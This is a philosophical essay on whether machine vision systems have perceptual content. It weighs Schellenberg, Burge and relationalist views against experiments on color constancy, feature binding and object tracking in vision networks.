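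Schellenberg's account of how capacities differ is less clear. In *Perceptual Capacities*, she says that what a capacity functions to single out determines which capacity it is. Yet she also says that we use different capacities when we single out a triangle by its three sides and by its three corners, even though both capacities single out exactly the same triangles. She can distinguish them by saying that one singles out instances of having three sides and the other instances of having three corners. But then a Russellian can say that the two perceptual states attribute different properties, and the example no longer shows that perception needs modes of presentation.

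Her better example is a sheet of graph paper, where one can see first one set of squares as standing out and then another, although the page has not changed. A Russellian might still say that the experience attributes different groupings to the squares, but it is harder to find a property of the page that corresponds to each grouping and is there whether or not anyone looks.

### Which conditions a machine could meet

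Schellenberg gives eight conditions on perceptual capacities, and a machine could easily meet several of them. The system must be able to use the capacity more than once. Some physical process and some information processing must underlie its use, but the physical process need not take place in neurons. The capacity must also be fallible, meaning that the system can use it when nothing suitable is there. An engineer could arrange this by copying the activations that normally accompany a white cup into a robot facing an empty table. If the robot then closed its gripper on nothing, its state might have the token content ⟨C(__), W(__)⟩.

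A system possesses a capacity if it would be in a position to single out any particular of the relevant type, given working sensors, a suitable distance, good light and no strange interference. One can test a robot for such a capacity by putting things in front of its camera. The system need never have used the capacity before, so a robot that learned entirely from simulated images could possess a capacity to single out real cups before it encountered one. Schellenberg adds that someone must have used the capacity successfully, but people have already done so with cups.

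Schellenberg also requires the capacity to have the function of singling out things of its type. Successful uses are more basic than unsuccessful ones, since we can explain what a perceiver does in hallucination only by saying what her capacities do when she perceives. Unlike the teleologists, Schellenberg thinks function does not depend on history. Someone who tells colours apart with an implant can have capacities with the same functions as anyone else's, and Swampman has all the capacities that Davidson had. A computer can also have what she calls a natural function, which does not depend on anyone's interpretation. So a network whose weights came together by chance could have the same capacities as one that engineers trained.

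If neither history nor an interpreter gives a capacity its function, something else must, and in *Perceptual Consciousness as a Mental Activity*, Schellenberg (2019) appeals to general relations between an organism and its environment, such as overall patterns in how it responds. These relations do not settle what the sorting robot's state S singles out. Under white lamps the robot would be in a position to single out parcels with P1, and under tinted lamps parcels with P2. Requiring good light helps only if we know which lamps are good for this robot. Schellenberg cannot appeal to the lamps it learned under, as a teleologist would, so she needs some other reason to say that the robot is making a mistake in warehouse B rather than correctly using a capacity to single out P2.

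Schellenberg also takes these capacities to be mental. She distinguishes a subject's use of a capacity from the lower levels of information processing and physical activity that support it. An encoder's computations could therefore provide the basis for a capacity without there being any subject who uses it. The eight conditions don't specify what makes a capacity mental, so meeting them would not settle whether a robot's capacities are mental.

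The thermometer makes this omission more pressing. Schellenberg accepts that a thermometer discriminates temperatures and that its reading either matches the temperature or does not, so in one sense the reading has accuracy conditions. The thermometer can also repeat a reading. Yet she treats repeatability and accuracy conditions together as the key signs of representational content. To exclude thermometers, she could say that they do not single anything out. The mercury responds to the temperature around it but does not separate one thing from its surroundings. Someone looking at an apple, however, has to find its edge among the leaves. A network that divides an image into objects does something much more like finding that edge, though it may still lack a mind.

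### Whether the capacities require consciousness

According to Schellenberg, using perceptual capacities in a sensory mode, such as seeing or touching, gives an experience its phenomenal character. If someone notices a chip in a white cup and begins to discriminate shades of white and grey, the phenomenal character of her experience changes even though the cup does not. On this view, any change in perceptual consciousness comes from a change in the capacities a person uses or in the sensory mode.

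It seems to follow that a robot would be conscious if it used perceptual capacities in a sensory mode. However, Schellenberg adds that using many of our capacities to discriminate and select things makes no difference to consciousness, even while we are perceiving. The robot's capacities might all be like this. Consciousness is therefore a result of using perceptual capacities in a certain way, and not one of her eight conditions. To apply the account to a robot, we would have to know whether a camera and a vision network are enough for a sensory mode. If they are, the theory implies that conscious machines are easy to build, and anyone who finds that implausible has to hold that a sensory mode requires more than a working sensor.

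Other philosophers doubt that the same capacities can explain both consciousness and our contact with particular objects. Openshaw and Weksler argue in *Perceptual capacitism* that, given the way Schellenberg distinguishes capacities, someone can perceive an object without using one. Suppose a robot's camera follows a parcel along a belt, but strange lighting makes the robot misjudge the parcel's colour, shape and size. It uses its capacities for those properties and fails each time, yet we may be tempted to say that it still sees the parcel. Schellenberg would need a capacity that singles out the parcel despite these errors. A capacity to single out moving things might serve, but we could imagine a case in which the parcel is also standing still and only seems to move.

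### Burge's constancy criterion

Burge's *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) offers a more definite test. He distinguishes perception from sensory registration, in which a system's states vary usefully with the stimulus. A plant that grows towards the light registers light. Perception also requires perceptual constancy for features or things in the environment.

Lightness gives a simple example. The amount of light that reaches a camera from a matt surface depends on its reflectance multiplied by the illumination. A sheet of paper that reflects 80 per cent of the light sends the camera 40 units under 50 units of illumination, and so does a darker sheet that reflects 40 per cent under 100 units. A system that registers only the amount of light will respond to both sheets in the same way.

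Suppose that each sheet hangs on a wall that reflects 90 per cent of the light. The wall sends 45 units in the dim light and 90 in the bright light. The ratio of sheet to wall is 40/45 (about 0.89) for the light sheet and 40/90 (about 0.44) for the dark one. If someone moves the light sheet into the bright light, it sends 80 units and the wall behind it sends 90, so the ratio is still about 0.89. A system that uses this ratio can distinguish the sheets when they send the same amount of light, and can treat a sheet as the same when the amount it sends changes.

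One can state the criterion for a network in similar terms. Let d be a distal feature, such as a reflectance, and k the viewing conditions, such as the illumination and the angle. Together they produce a proximal stimulus g(d, k). A network has a constancy for d over a range of conditions if it has a type of state that (1) occurs for d throughout the range, even where the stimuli g(d, k) differ greatly, and (2) does not occur for other features under those conditions, even where the light from the object itself is the same. Without the second requirement, a network that went into the same state for every stimulus would meet the criterion.

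The sorting robot lacks constancy for reflectance across changes in lamp colour, since P1 under white lamps and P2 under tinted ones both put it in S. A teleologist could still say that S represents P1, but for Burge, whether it does depends on what else the robot can do. If S just follows the light at the camera, it is sensory registration, however useful it is for sorting parcels. If S stays the same when the lamps are dimmer or the parcel is in shadow, and still distinguishes P1 from P2, then the robot has some constancy for reflectance, and the tinted lamps cause an illusion. Human colour constancy also fails in some kinds of light, so a machine's constancies need not be perfect. Researchers can measure how far trained networks have them.

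As Phillips and Block report in *Debate on Unconscious Perception*, Burge requires not only constancy but also that perception belong to the individual and not merely to, for instance, its visuomotor system. He does not think either condition requires consciousness, and he counts blindsight as perception. He attributes perception to animals as simple as bees and jumping spiders because he finds constancies in them, but not to amoebas, which can respond to stimuli and act without perceiving.

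Burge developed his criterion for animals, but his definition of constancy also applies to machines. The requirement about individuals is harder to apply. A bee's perception guides what the whole animal does, such as flying to a flower. A vision encoder on a server has no obvious counterpart to such action, even if its constancies are excellent. A robot that uses the encoder's states to approach a cup, avoid a lamp and stop at the edge of a table is a much better candidate. Someone who holds that only living things are individuals in Burge's sense would still exclude the robot, but would have to explain what being alive adds to perceiving the cup.

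### Features from a point of view

Burge also uses constancies to account for the structure of perceptual content. A perceptual attributive is the part of a perceptual content that attributes a feature, such as being round, in a way that depends on the perceiver's point of view. Someone who looks at a plate from above and then from the side sees it as round both times, but its roundness is presented to her differently because the plate projects first a circle and then an ellipse onto her retina. Constancy unites the many ways of presenting one shape.

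A network may or may not preserve the differences between views of the same shape. If its later layers record only that a plate is round, it has one way of attributing roundness at that stage. If they record roundness together with the plate's tilt relative to the camera, it has different states that attribute the same shape. These states are different modes of presentation only if they could have picked out different shapes. For example, if the system had always used a lens that distorted only tilted views, the state for tilted round things might have picked out ovals.

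A coin seen at an angle looks round, but its appearance also changes in some respect. Schellenberg suggests that the perceiver is aware of a second property of the coin, one that depends on its shape and the viewing conditions and that would be available to anyone in the same place. This property is in the world, so a Russellian could include it in the content. Finding that a network represents both roundness and this second property would therefore not show whether its content was Fregean or Russellian.

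Burge and Schellenberg also disagree about the role of individual objects in perceptual content. On Burge's view, a content can contain an element like the word "that", which refers to an object if there is one and remains in place if there is not. The object itself is not part of the content, and he calls the suggestion that he leaves a hole for it "rather silly". Schellenberg objects that two experiences of different objects could then have exactly the same content. If someone replaced a robot's cup with a similar one while its camera was off, Burge could say that the robot's content had stayed the same and now applied to a different cup. Schellenberg would say that its token content had changed, though the robot would behave the same way on either description.

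### The case against accuracy conditions

Relationalists, including John Campbell, Charles Travis and Bill Brewer, hold that to perceive is to stand in a relation of awareness to things themselves. Brewer argues that neither a relation nor the event of standing in it can be accurate or inaccurate. If a straight stick looks bent in water and someone concludes that it is bent, then on Brewer's view she has seen the stick, and the error is in how she responded to what she saw.

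Travis argues that how things look does not determine a content. A peccary, a piglike animal, may look exactly like a pig, but it may also look like a tapir or a wax model of a peccary. Experience cannot coherently represent it as all of these, and nothing in its look favours one. Campbell's argument concerns thought about particular things. To know which cup someone means by "that cup", a person needs to be acquainted with the cup itself, and a description that would fit any similar cup is not enough.

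Schellenberg (2017), in *In Defense of Perceptual Content*, accepts much of this. She agrees that relations are neither accurate nor inaccurate, but says that when people call an experience accurate, they mean its content. Even if perception could never be mistaken, this would imply only that its content was always accurate. She answers Travis by distinguishing two uses of "looks". We can say that the peccary looks like many other things, or that it looks a specific way in colour and shape, and the first depends on the second. She replies to Campbell that token contents already depend on the particular cup, so content need not be a description that any similar cup would fit.

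Her positive argument for content has five steps:

1. To perceive something, a person must discriminate it and single it out.
2. Doing so requires a perceptual capacity.
3. A state that results from using such a capacity is repeatable and has accuracy conditions.
4. She is therefore representing the thing by using the capacity.
5. So her perceptual state has content as part of its nature.

The last step matters because anyone could describe a perceptual state in words and associate the description with it. We can do the same with a painting, but it does not follow that the painting has the description's content.

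Relationalists are likely to resist the third step. A capacity can fail without producing anything inaccurate, as when a diseased heart fails to pump or a robot's gripper misses a cup. Someone's failure to single out an instance of white does not by itself show that her state is inaccurate. Schellenberg's case is stronger when the failure involves a specific error. If a grey cup looks white to someone, she fails to detect its greyness and also expects it to match the white cups. Relationalists can attribute this error to her expectation, but they then have to explain why the cup still looks white after she learns that it is grey and stops expecting it to match.

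### Relations without content

Relationalists hold that even people have neither Russellian nor Fregean perceptual content, so they think we should instead ask whether a robot stands in the perceptual relation to the things around it. They think of this relation as awareness of an object, such as a cup, or acquaintance with it, so a causal chain from the cup through a camera to a network is not enough.

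Campbell allows that the information processing behind human vision involves representations, but he assigns them to subpersonal processes that help reveal the environment to a person, not to her perception itself. He could say the same about a vision encoder. Its activations might represent edges, colours and even objects without anyone perceiving them. Studying what a network represents could then help us understand a possible basis for perception in a machine, much as studying the visual cortex does for humans, but it would not show that the machine perceives.

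The relation also seems to require consciousness. *Unconscious perception reconsidered* explains why unconscious perception can seem incoherent on a traditional relationalist view. If perceiving a cup means that the cup is present to one's awareness, a robot without consciousness cannot perceive it. A relationalist could revise the theory to allow unconscious perception, but would then have to say which relation an unconscious perceiver has to the cup that a camera lacks.

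### What a robot would have to do

Suppose a robot sees a white cup on a table and reaches for it. The theories require different things of it.

| Theory | What the robot needs | Role of consciousness | Content if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schellenberg | mental capacities that function to single out cups and instances of white | follows if it uses the capacities in a sensory mode | singular modes of presentation of this cup and its whiteness |
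| Burge | constancies for features such as shape and lightness, which belong to the robot as an individual | not necessary | the cup's features, presented from a point of view |
| Relationalists | acquaintance with the cup, or awareness of it | usually part of the relation | none |

An experimenter could dim the lamps, turn the cup and put similar cups beside it to see whether the robot still picks out the right one. Success would be direct evidence that the robot met Burge's first condition, and some evidence that it had the discriminating abilities Schellenberg describes. It would not show that these abilities were mental, or that the robot was an individual in Burge's sense. A relationalist could accept every result and still deny that the robot had seen the cup.

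## Evidence that vision networks represent objects and their properties

For a vision network to have content with Russellian structure, its states must represent a distal property, such as the colour of a book's cover, and attribute it to an object or at least to something at a place. An experimenter can dim the lamps above a robot to test whether its states track the cup on the table or only the light from it. Researchers have run similar tests on vision networks, and the results bear on whether these networks have Russellian content.

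### The distality problem

When red books cause a state R through a camera, R carries information about every link in the causal chain, including the reflectance of the cover, the light coming off it and the pixel values. The distality problem is the question of which link R represents.

Correlations in the training data may not settle whether a network's state represents a surface's reflectance or the light that reaches the camera. As before, let g(d, k) be that light, for a surface with reflectance d under lamp k. Suppose engineers train a network only on photographs taken under one lamp, k₀, and surfaces with different reflectances always send different light to the camera. Each d then corresponds to exactly one value of g(d, k₀), and each value to one d, so any state that correlates perfectly with the reflectance also correlates perfectly with the light. Adding more photographs taken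 under the same lamp would not change this.

A second lamp, k₁, can show whether a state follows the light or the reflectance. A state that follows the light will change when the lamp does, but will stay the same if another surface sends the same light under k₁ as d sent under k₀. A state that follows the reflectance will do the opposite. Constancy experiments rely on comparisons like these, and for shape and size the experimenter varies the viewpoint or distance while keeping the object the same.

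However, even perfect constancy would not rule out one proximal interpretation, that R represents only that the image belongs to the enormous set of pixel patterns that put the network into R. This is like the suggestion that the stop sign detector's blink means whatever triggers it. No further image could refute this interpretation, because the network's own responses define the set. Constancy experiments can therefore rule out simple proximal contents, such as a certain amount of reddish light at a certain spot, but ruling out this interpretation requires an argument about error, such as the teleologist's appeal to what training selected R for.

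### Training under one light and under many

Flachot, Akbarinia and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Models for color discrimination and color constancy*, compared networks that differed only in the lighting of their training pictures. Deep65 was trained under a single kind of daylight, and DeepCC under a wide range of natural lights. Each picture was a computer-generated view of a room with one floating object, which had the reflectance of one of 1,600 Munsell chips (standard colour samples). The network had to identify the chip.

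Deep65 named the right chip in 86 per cent of new pictures of the kind it had trained on, and DeepCC did so in 76 per cent of its own, harder pictures. The researchers then tested both versions with the room lit by four lights that neither had been trained on. Median accuracy across chips and lights was 80 per cent for DeepCC and 0 for Deep65. When DeepCC was wrong, it usually chose a neighbouring chip.

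Deep65's success under one light is therefore no reason to say that its states represented reflectance rather than reflected light. It was not simply matching the reflected light either, since most of its errors were larger than the change of light could explain. DeepCC is a much better candidate for representing surface colour, although it too did best under lights with the colours of ordinary daylight.

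In another test, the researchers cut the object out of one picture and put it in a room lit by a different light, without changing the object's pixels. A network that judged colour from those pixels alone would have given the same answer as before, but DeepCC's median accuracy fell to 0, and its errors tended to be larger the more the two lights differed. DeepCC was evidently using the surroundings to correct for the light, so it made the wrong correction when the object was moved. If DeepCC represents surface colour, these errors are illusions, much like those that people have when a scene misleads them about the lighting.

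Copies of DeepCC did not all depend on the same cues. When the researchers removed the six coloured patches on the back wall of the room, one copy's accuracy fell by about 20 per cent and another's by 41 per cent. Networks with other architectures also reached high colour constancy, though some arranged colours internally in ways quite unlike the three dimensions of human colour vision. These internal differences are differences in the vehicle of representation, so all the networks could still attribute the same surface colours.

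The experiment is evidence that DeepCC has property-involving content. It does not test for object-involving content, because only one thing in each room varied in colour and the network never had to distinguish between two objects.

### People and a network in the same scenes

Heidari-Gorji, Gil Rodriguez and Gegenfurtner (2026), in *Human-Aligned Evaluation of a Pixel-wise DNN Color Constancy Model*, gave people and a network the same task. In virtual reality, 20 people memorised the look of a grey lizard under neutral light. The light then changed colour, and after a minute to adapt, they had to pick the lizard from five candidates.

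The candidates put the distal and the proximal in direct competition. One had the same reflectance as the original lizard. Another sent the eye the same light, under the new lamp, as the original had sent under the neutral one. Two more lay between these in colour, and a fifth lay beyond the reflectance match. Let R be the position of the reflectance match on this colour scale, T the position of the reflected-light match, and M the colour that a person's choices imply. The constancy index is

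CCI = 100 × |T − M| / |T − R|.

Someone who matches the surface scores 100 per cent, and someone who matches the light scores 0. If T is at 0, R at 20 and M at 15, the index is 75 per cent.

The network takes a picture and estimates the reflectance at every pixel. It had learned to do this from other rendered images, and the researchers then retrained its second half on pictures of the two test scenes, an office and a landscape, with all the usual cues to the lighting present. They scored its estimates with the same index. With all the cues present, both people and the network showed high constancy. The table gives the change in the index, in percentage points, when the researchers removed one cue at a time.

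| What the researchers changed | People, indoors | Network, indoors | People, outdoors | Network, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the colour reaching the eye from the surface under the lizard constant | −23.8 | −17.0 | −14.4 | −16.1 |
| Added a bright object that looked neutral under every light | −8.0 | −0.1 | −1.4 | −11.2 |
| Shifted the average colour of the scene by adding objects | −23.3 | −37.1 | −13.6 | −64.0 |
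| Shifted the average colour by recolouring the surroundings | −75.7 | −87.1 | −72.9 | −78.4 |

Recolouring the surroundings impaired both the most, as one would expect of a system that estimates the light from the whole scene and then corrects for it. Disagreement was greatest when objects were added outdoors, but Heidari-Gorji and colleagues warn that the network's estimates for the five lizards were so close together in that condition that small differences could change the index a lot. On a measure of overall agreement, where 1 is how well people agree with one another, the network scored 0.76 and the best of the older algorithms about 0.57.

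This test is less demanding than the test of DeepCC in one way, because the network had already trained on these scenes under the same five lights and could have learned a separate correction for each light. But the design shows directly whether an estimate lies nearer to the surface or to the light, and with all the cues present it lay near the surface.

The results support property-involving content of a simple kind. Because the network assigns a reflectance to every pixel, its output can be accurate or inaccurate about what is at each place. But the researchers marked which pixels belonged to which lizard and averaged the network's estimates for each one. The network did not have to treat those pixels as parts of one lizard, so the experiment does not support object-involving content.

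### Size and shape in vision-language models

Much less is known about size and shape. In *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 155 models with pictures and videos, mostly photographs. A typical test might pair a picture of a plate seen from the side, which projects an ellipse, with a question about the plate's real shape. Mean accuracy was 72 per cent for shape, 59 per cent for colour and 58 per cent for size. Some small models scored below 20 per cent, while GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced, scored above 90. Models with ten times as many parameters scored about 12 percentage points higher on average, so these means probably understate what the largest recent models can do.

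A correct answer here is weaker evidence than a correct choice of chip. A model may output "round" because plates usually are round, even if its visual states haven't registered the tilt. Sun and colleagues raise this worry when they distinguish functional constancy, which is real stability under physical changes, from correlational constancy, which is a by-product of exposure to a lot of data. One test would be to photograph an oval plate from an angle at which it projects a circle. Knowledge about plates would then favour the wrong answer, and only a model that took the angle into account would get it right. So far, the results give weak support to property-involving content, and they don't show which internal states, if any, have it.

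Earlier work had suggested that networks hardly use shape. Robert Geirhos and colleagues reported in 2018 that networks trained on labelled photographs tended to classify things by texture, so that they classified a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. Networks trained on pictures with altered textures relied much more on shape. Texture is a property of the animal, as shape is, so the finding leaves open whether the first networks represented the animal's texture or only patterns in the image. Testing that would again mean varying the light and the distance. The finding does show that a state that detects cats in ordinary photographs may be responding to a different property from the one its engineers intended.

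### Why a list of features is not enough

The binding problem is that a system could represent distal properties without attributing them to anything. A network that only lists what it has detected will produce the same list (red, blue, square, circle) for a red square beside a blue circle as for a blue square beside a red circle. As in the earlier case of the book and the cup, such a state cannot have the content that the square is red.

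Adding up activations can have the same effect. Suppose a network represents red, blue, square and circle with vectors r, b, s and c, represents each object by adding its colour to its shape, and represents the whole picture by adding up the objects. Then

(r + s) + (b + c) = (b + s) + (r + c),

and the two pictures get the same vector. One solution is a separate detector for each combination, but ten colours and twenty shapes already require 200 detectors, and a new colour would require twenty more. Another is to keep the sums for different places apart.

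Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*, tested whether SigLIP, a widely used encoder, distinguishes pictures that contain the same features in different combinations. Like most recent encoders, SigLIP is a vision transformer, which divides an image into small square patches and computes a vector for each one. Each test picture had a small target among 10 to 50 other shapes. The target was a circle or an upright triangle in red, yellow or purple, giving six possible answers. The researchers made a second version of each picture in which the target had swapped its colour, its shape or both with another object. The swap left the number of objects of each colour and each shape unchanged, so a list of features could not distinguish the two pictures.

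A pair counted as correct only if both pictures got the right answer, which would happen by chance 2.8 per cent of the time. A small classifier that received a single vector for the whole image got at most 3.5 per cent of the pairs right. Another classifier, which could learn which patches to give more weight to without being told where the target was, got 93.5 per cent right. Both classifiers used the same encoder, so the patches contained the information about which colour went with which shape, and condensing the image into one vector had lost it.

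Binding explains only part of this result. The targets were tiny, so an average over the whole picture would dilute any information about them. In a version with only black shapes, where no colours needed matching, the single vector still did about 35 percentage points worse than the selective classifier. Photographs were also much harder. When the task was to give the colours of two things of the same kind in one photograph, such as two animals, the selective method got both right only 17 per cent of the time, against about 4 per cent for the single vector. Even with the right location supplied, the figure was 33 per cent.

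For simple shapes, then, the patches support property-involving content with some structure, roughly that something at this place is red and round. The single vector supports neither this kind of content nor object-involving content. Michalkiewicz and colleagues found that the vector worked almost perfectly when the target was alone in the picture, so a test with one object at a time could not have revealed the difference.

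### Decoding a feature and showing that the system uses it

The classifiers in that experiment are probes, small programs that researchers train to read a feature off a network's activations. If a probe succeeds on new images, the activations carry information about the feature, but the network may not use that information. Suppose a probe can read each parcel's age off a sorting robot's activations, because old cardboard is slightly yellow. If the robot never treats old and new parcels differently, age does not help explain what it does.

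A powerful probe can also perform part of the recognition itself. An image's pixel values contain nearly all the information an encoder could extract from the image, so a large enough probe could learn to recognise books directly from them, but that would not show that the pixel values represent books. Researchers therefore keep probes simple or check whether different kinds of probe give the same result.

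An intervention tests whether a network uses a feature that its activations seem to carry. The researcher changes those activations, leaves the image alone, and checks whether the network's later states or outputs change as expected if it uses the feature. For example, if changing the activations that seem to encode a square's colour makes the network call the square blue, the network was using those activations to determine the square's colour. A change that only makes the network perform worse is less informative, since almost any damage would do that.

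Decoding alone shows only that a network's state carries information, and three of the four views require more than that for perceptual content. The functionalist defines a state partly by its effects, the teleologist requires it to have been useful, and Schellenberg asks what the system can do with it.

### Which patches belong together

A book in a photograph usually covers many patches. To represent it as one thing, a vision transformer would have to treat those patches as belonging together. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained a probe to say whether two patches came from the same object. If x and y are the vectors for the two patches, the probe computes

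p = σ(xᵀW₁ᵀW₂y + b),

where W₁ and W₂ are matrices and b is a number, all learned from examples, and σ turns any number into a probability. In effect, it picks out a few dimensions of each vector and measures how well they match.

Most pairs of patches come from different objects, so always answering "different" would be right 72.6 per cent of the time. The probe reached 90.2 per cent on the encoder DINOv2-Large, 82.9 per cent on CLIP, which learned by matching pictures with captions, and only 76.3 per cent on MAE, which learned by filling in missing parts of pictures. All of these are vision transformers, so the difference probably comes from what they learned to do. Learning to fill in missing pixels, the case raised earlier, seems to have led MAE to track objects only slightly.

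A probe could do well at telling whether two patches belong to the same object just by recognising kinds of things, since a patch of dog and a patch of chair are never parts of one object. Li and colleagues therefore made a picture with two identical red cars, a third red car of another make, and a red boat. In the middle layers, the probe's scores increasingly separated one car from another. In the later layers, patches from different red cars scored as if they belonged to the same object. The encoder thus has information about separate cars in its middle layers but loses much of it later, so a claim about what the encoder represents has to specify the layer.

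The researchers also altered the part of the activations that the probe relies on. Shuffling it, so that patches received one another's values, reduced a standard score for outlining individual objects from 35.1 to 28.2. Giving all the patches of an object a shared value raised the score to 37.0. The increase is stronger evidence than the decrease, because random damage would not be expected to help. However, the researchers used the correct outlines to calculate the shared values, and after each change they retrained the program that draws the outlines. They say they have not established a causal relationship between binding and performance.

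Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, looked more closely at what this kind of probe detects. Two patches of one object are usually close together, so a probe might do well by linking neighbours. For pairs of patches that really did belong to one object, Singal found that the probability of the probe linking them fell with their distance d, roughly according to

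P(d) = a·e^(−d/λ) + c.

For the encoder DINOv3 on one set of photographs, λ was about 5.5 patches and c about 0.43. The first term falls to 37 per cent of its initial value at that distance and is close to zero by 16 patches. On another set of photographs, accuracy on pairs from the same object fell from 97.5 per cent for the smallest objects to 61.6 per cent for the largest.

The part that remains at long distances seems to depend on the kind of object. The probe was 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same kind than two objects of different kinds, even after Singal allowed for distance and size. A simple comparison of patch similarity produced only about half this gap. Singal's paper is a single-author preprint, but the falling curve appeared with three kinds of probe and two collections of photographs. Its steepness varied a good deal with the probe, so the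 exact numbers reflect the method more than the encoder.

These findings provide only a little evidence that vision networks represent objects. They suggest that the middle layers group nearby patches into something like objects, which is part of what a state needs in order to represent that one thing is both red and square. This fits an existential content, on which there is something of a certain sort here. Object-involving content in the strict sense would change if someone replaced a book with a perfect copy. The copy would produce the same image and therefore the same activations, so no probe could detect the change. Russellians who think the book itself is part of the content will have to appeal to the causal connection between the book and the network. The experiments can show whether the network distinguishes the objects in front of it. DINOv2 does this for a few cars in its middle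 layers, but much less reliably for large objects or for several objects of one kind.

### Errors when objects share features

Vision-language models' answers also show binding failures. In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4o and three other models of its time on a search task from psychology. People easily find a green circle among red circles, however many there are, because only the target is green. They take longer to find a green L among red Ls and green Ts, because every distractor shares the target's colour or shape. The models were perfect on the first search even with 50 distractors. On the second, they were right about 90 per cent of the time with five objects and much less often with more.

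The models' descriptions of pictures contained more errors when more of the objects shared colours and shapes. If a picture has a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle, a model that mixes up the features may report a yellow X. People make the same kind of mistake when they have to answer very quickly. Such an error counts in favour of content because the report attributes yellow to the X and is false, whereas a state that merely listed yellow and X would have been accurate. But the model may have made the false attribution only when it put its answer into words, so the report alone does not show that a visual state attributed the colour.

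In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) studied the internal workings of Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters. They showed it pictures of four objects, each with its own colour and shape, and had it complete a sentence about the colour of one of them. They hypothesised that the model first locates the object, then uses that location to look up the colour.

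For each patch, a layer of the model computes a vector called a key, which affects how strongly other parts of the model attend to that patch. The researchers calculated the average difference D between the keys at two places, A and B. They then added D to the keys of the object at A and subtracted it from the keys of the object at B, without changing the picture or the question. If the model looks up colours by place, it should now answer a question about the object at A with the colour of the object at B. When they changed the keys in layers 21 to 28, the model did so in 93 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the pair of places. Changing the keys in earlier layers instead had far less effect.

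This is the best evidence so far that a network attributes properties to things. The intervention changed which colour went with which shape without changing the list of colours and shapes. In terms of the earlier example, it turned an answer that fits a red square and a blue circle into one that fits a blue square and a red circle. If the network's state only listed features, there would be no pairing for the intervention to change.

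Assouel and colleagues could also repair some of the model's errors. The model's information about place was weaker when objects shared features. With sixteen objects, it named a missing object correctly 79 per cent of the time when the researchers used nine colours and nine shapes, but only 59 per cent when they used four of each, so that more objects shared features. Copying in the stronger information about place from the nine-colour pictures raised accuracy on the four-colour pictures to 70 per cent, so the errors came partly from weak information about place.

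The result supports property-involving content, and something close to its existential form, such as the content that the thing at this place is red. It doesn't favour object-involving content, because the index belongs to the place, and any object there would get the same one. The layers also process the words of the question along with the picture. Someone who thinks perception ends before language begins could therefore accept the result and place the content in the model's judgement about what it sees.

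### Looking at one object at a time

People avoid binding errors by attending to things one after another. Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) asked in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* whether models can do the same. They first confirmed that a later Qwen model represents a red T and a red L in partly similar ways, as expected if it has a reusable code for red. When the model searched for a target, it attended mostly to distractors that shared a feature with the target. Reusable codes let a model represent new combinations of features, but they also make binding errors possible.

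The researchers then trained one version of the model to answer directly and another to list the coordinates, colour and shape of each object before answering. Both learned to say whether a picture contained a target, such as a blue H, from training pictures that contained at most one target. When the test pictures contained several targets, which should make the task easier, only the version that listed the objects first still did well. In a counting task with more objects than in training, the accuracy of the version that answered directly fell to 0 per cent for the larger numbers. It had picked up regularities in the training pictures instead of learning to find or count objects. Its accuracy in training was consistent with either explanation, so the difference appeared only when the number of objects changed.

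Haputhanthri and colleagues tested whether pointing depends on how a model processes the picture. They examined Molmo, an open model trained to point at objects by writing their coordinates. While Molmo wrote an object's coordinates, its attention in the middle layers was on that object. When the researchers replaced the attention pattern for one object with the pattern for another, Molmo became more likely to write the second object's coordinates. Its attention therefore helped determine what it pointed at.

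The same method showed that Molmo keeps track of what it has counted. When the researchers moved its attention ahead to a later object, it continued from there and skipped the ones in between. When they moved its attention back to an object it had already counted, it went on to the uncounted objects instead of starting again from that one. Some of its states thus distinguish objects it has counted from objects it has not, even if the objects are alike. Of these results, this one comes closest to supporting object-involving content.

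These interventions require access to a model's activations, so researchers run them on open models, which are much smaller than the leading commercial models of 2026. The larger models may make fewer binding errors or bind features differently.

Molmo's record might still be of places rather than objects. Objects in a still picture don't move, so tracking an object and tracking its place give the same result. A video could distinguish the two. Suppose a model has counted one of two identical cups, and someone then swaps them in full view. If the model recorded only the cup's place, it will point to the wrong cup when asked which one it has already counted.

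## Whether a machine can represent one thing under two modes of presentation

A model that counts a cup and later points to it has tracked one object, but it may have only one way of picking that object out. Frege's test for a second mode of presentation is whether a rational subject could accept a claim about an object under one representation and doubt it under the other, as an astronomer can with Hesperus and Phosphorus.

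The test requires more than uneven knowledge. Someone may remember a friend's birthday when she sees his face but not when she reads his name, and still have no doubt that the face and the name belong to the same man.

### One dog seen as two

Most discussions of Frege cases concern names and beliefs. Millar (2016), in *Frege's Puzzle for Perception*, argues that the puzzle also arises for perception. In the paper's example, a very long dog called Stretch stands curled around a post that hides his middle. A passer-by sees his back half to the left of the post and his front half to the right, and at first the scene looks to her like two dogs. Later she sees the same scene from the same spot, and it looks to her like one long dog.

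Millar points out three differences between her experiences. They differ in phenomenal character. They have different effects, because she gives a biscuit to every dog she meets and only the first experience makes her take out two. They also give her different reasons, since taking out two biscuits is sensible in the first case and silly in the second.

Millar argues against the view that Stretch himself is a constituent of the content. On that view, both experiences attribute the same locations to the same dog, so the first could represent two dogs only by representing that Stretch is not identical to Stretch. Millar doubts that ordinary vision ever represents something impossible. If it does, as some philosophers say of the waterfall illusion, the viewer notices at once that something is odd, but nothing seems odd about two dogs behind a post. He also denies that the viewer sees the scene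 correctly and then misjudges it, because the visual system groups visible parts into objects quickly and automatically, before any judgement.

He thinks the vehicle reply fails here too. Two names can stand for one person because using a different name does not by itself imply that there is a different person. Visual representations are more like maps. Suppose a mapmaker thinks Canada is two countries and colours the south red and the north yellow. Her map represents two countries where there is only one, rather than representing Canada in two ways.

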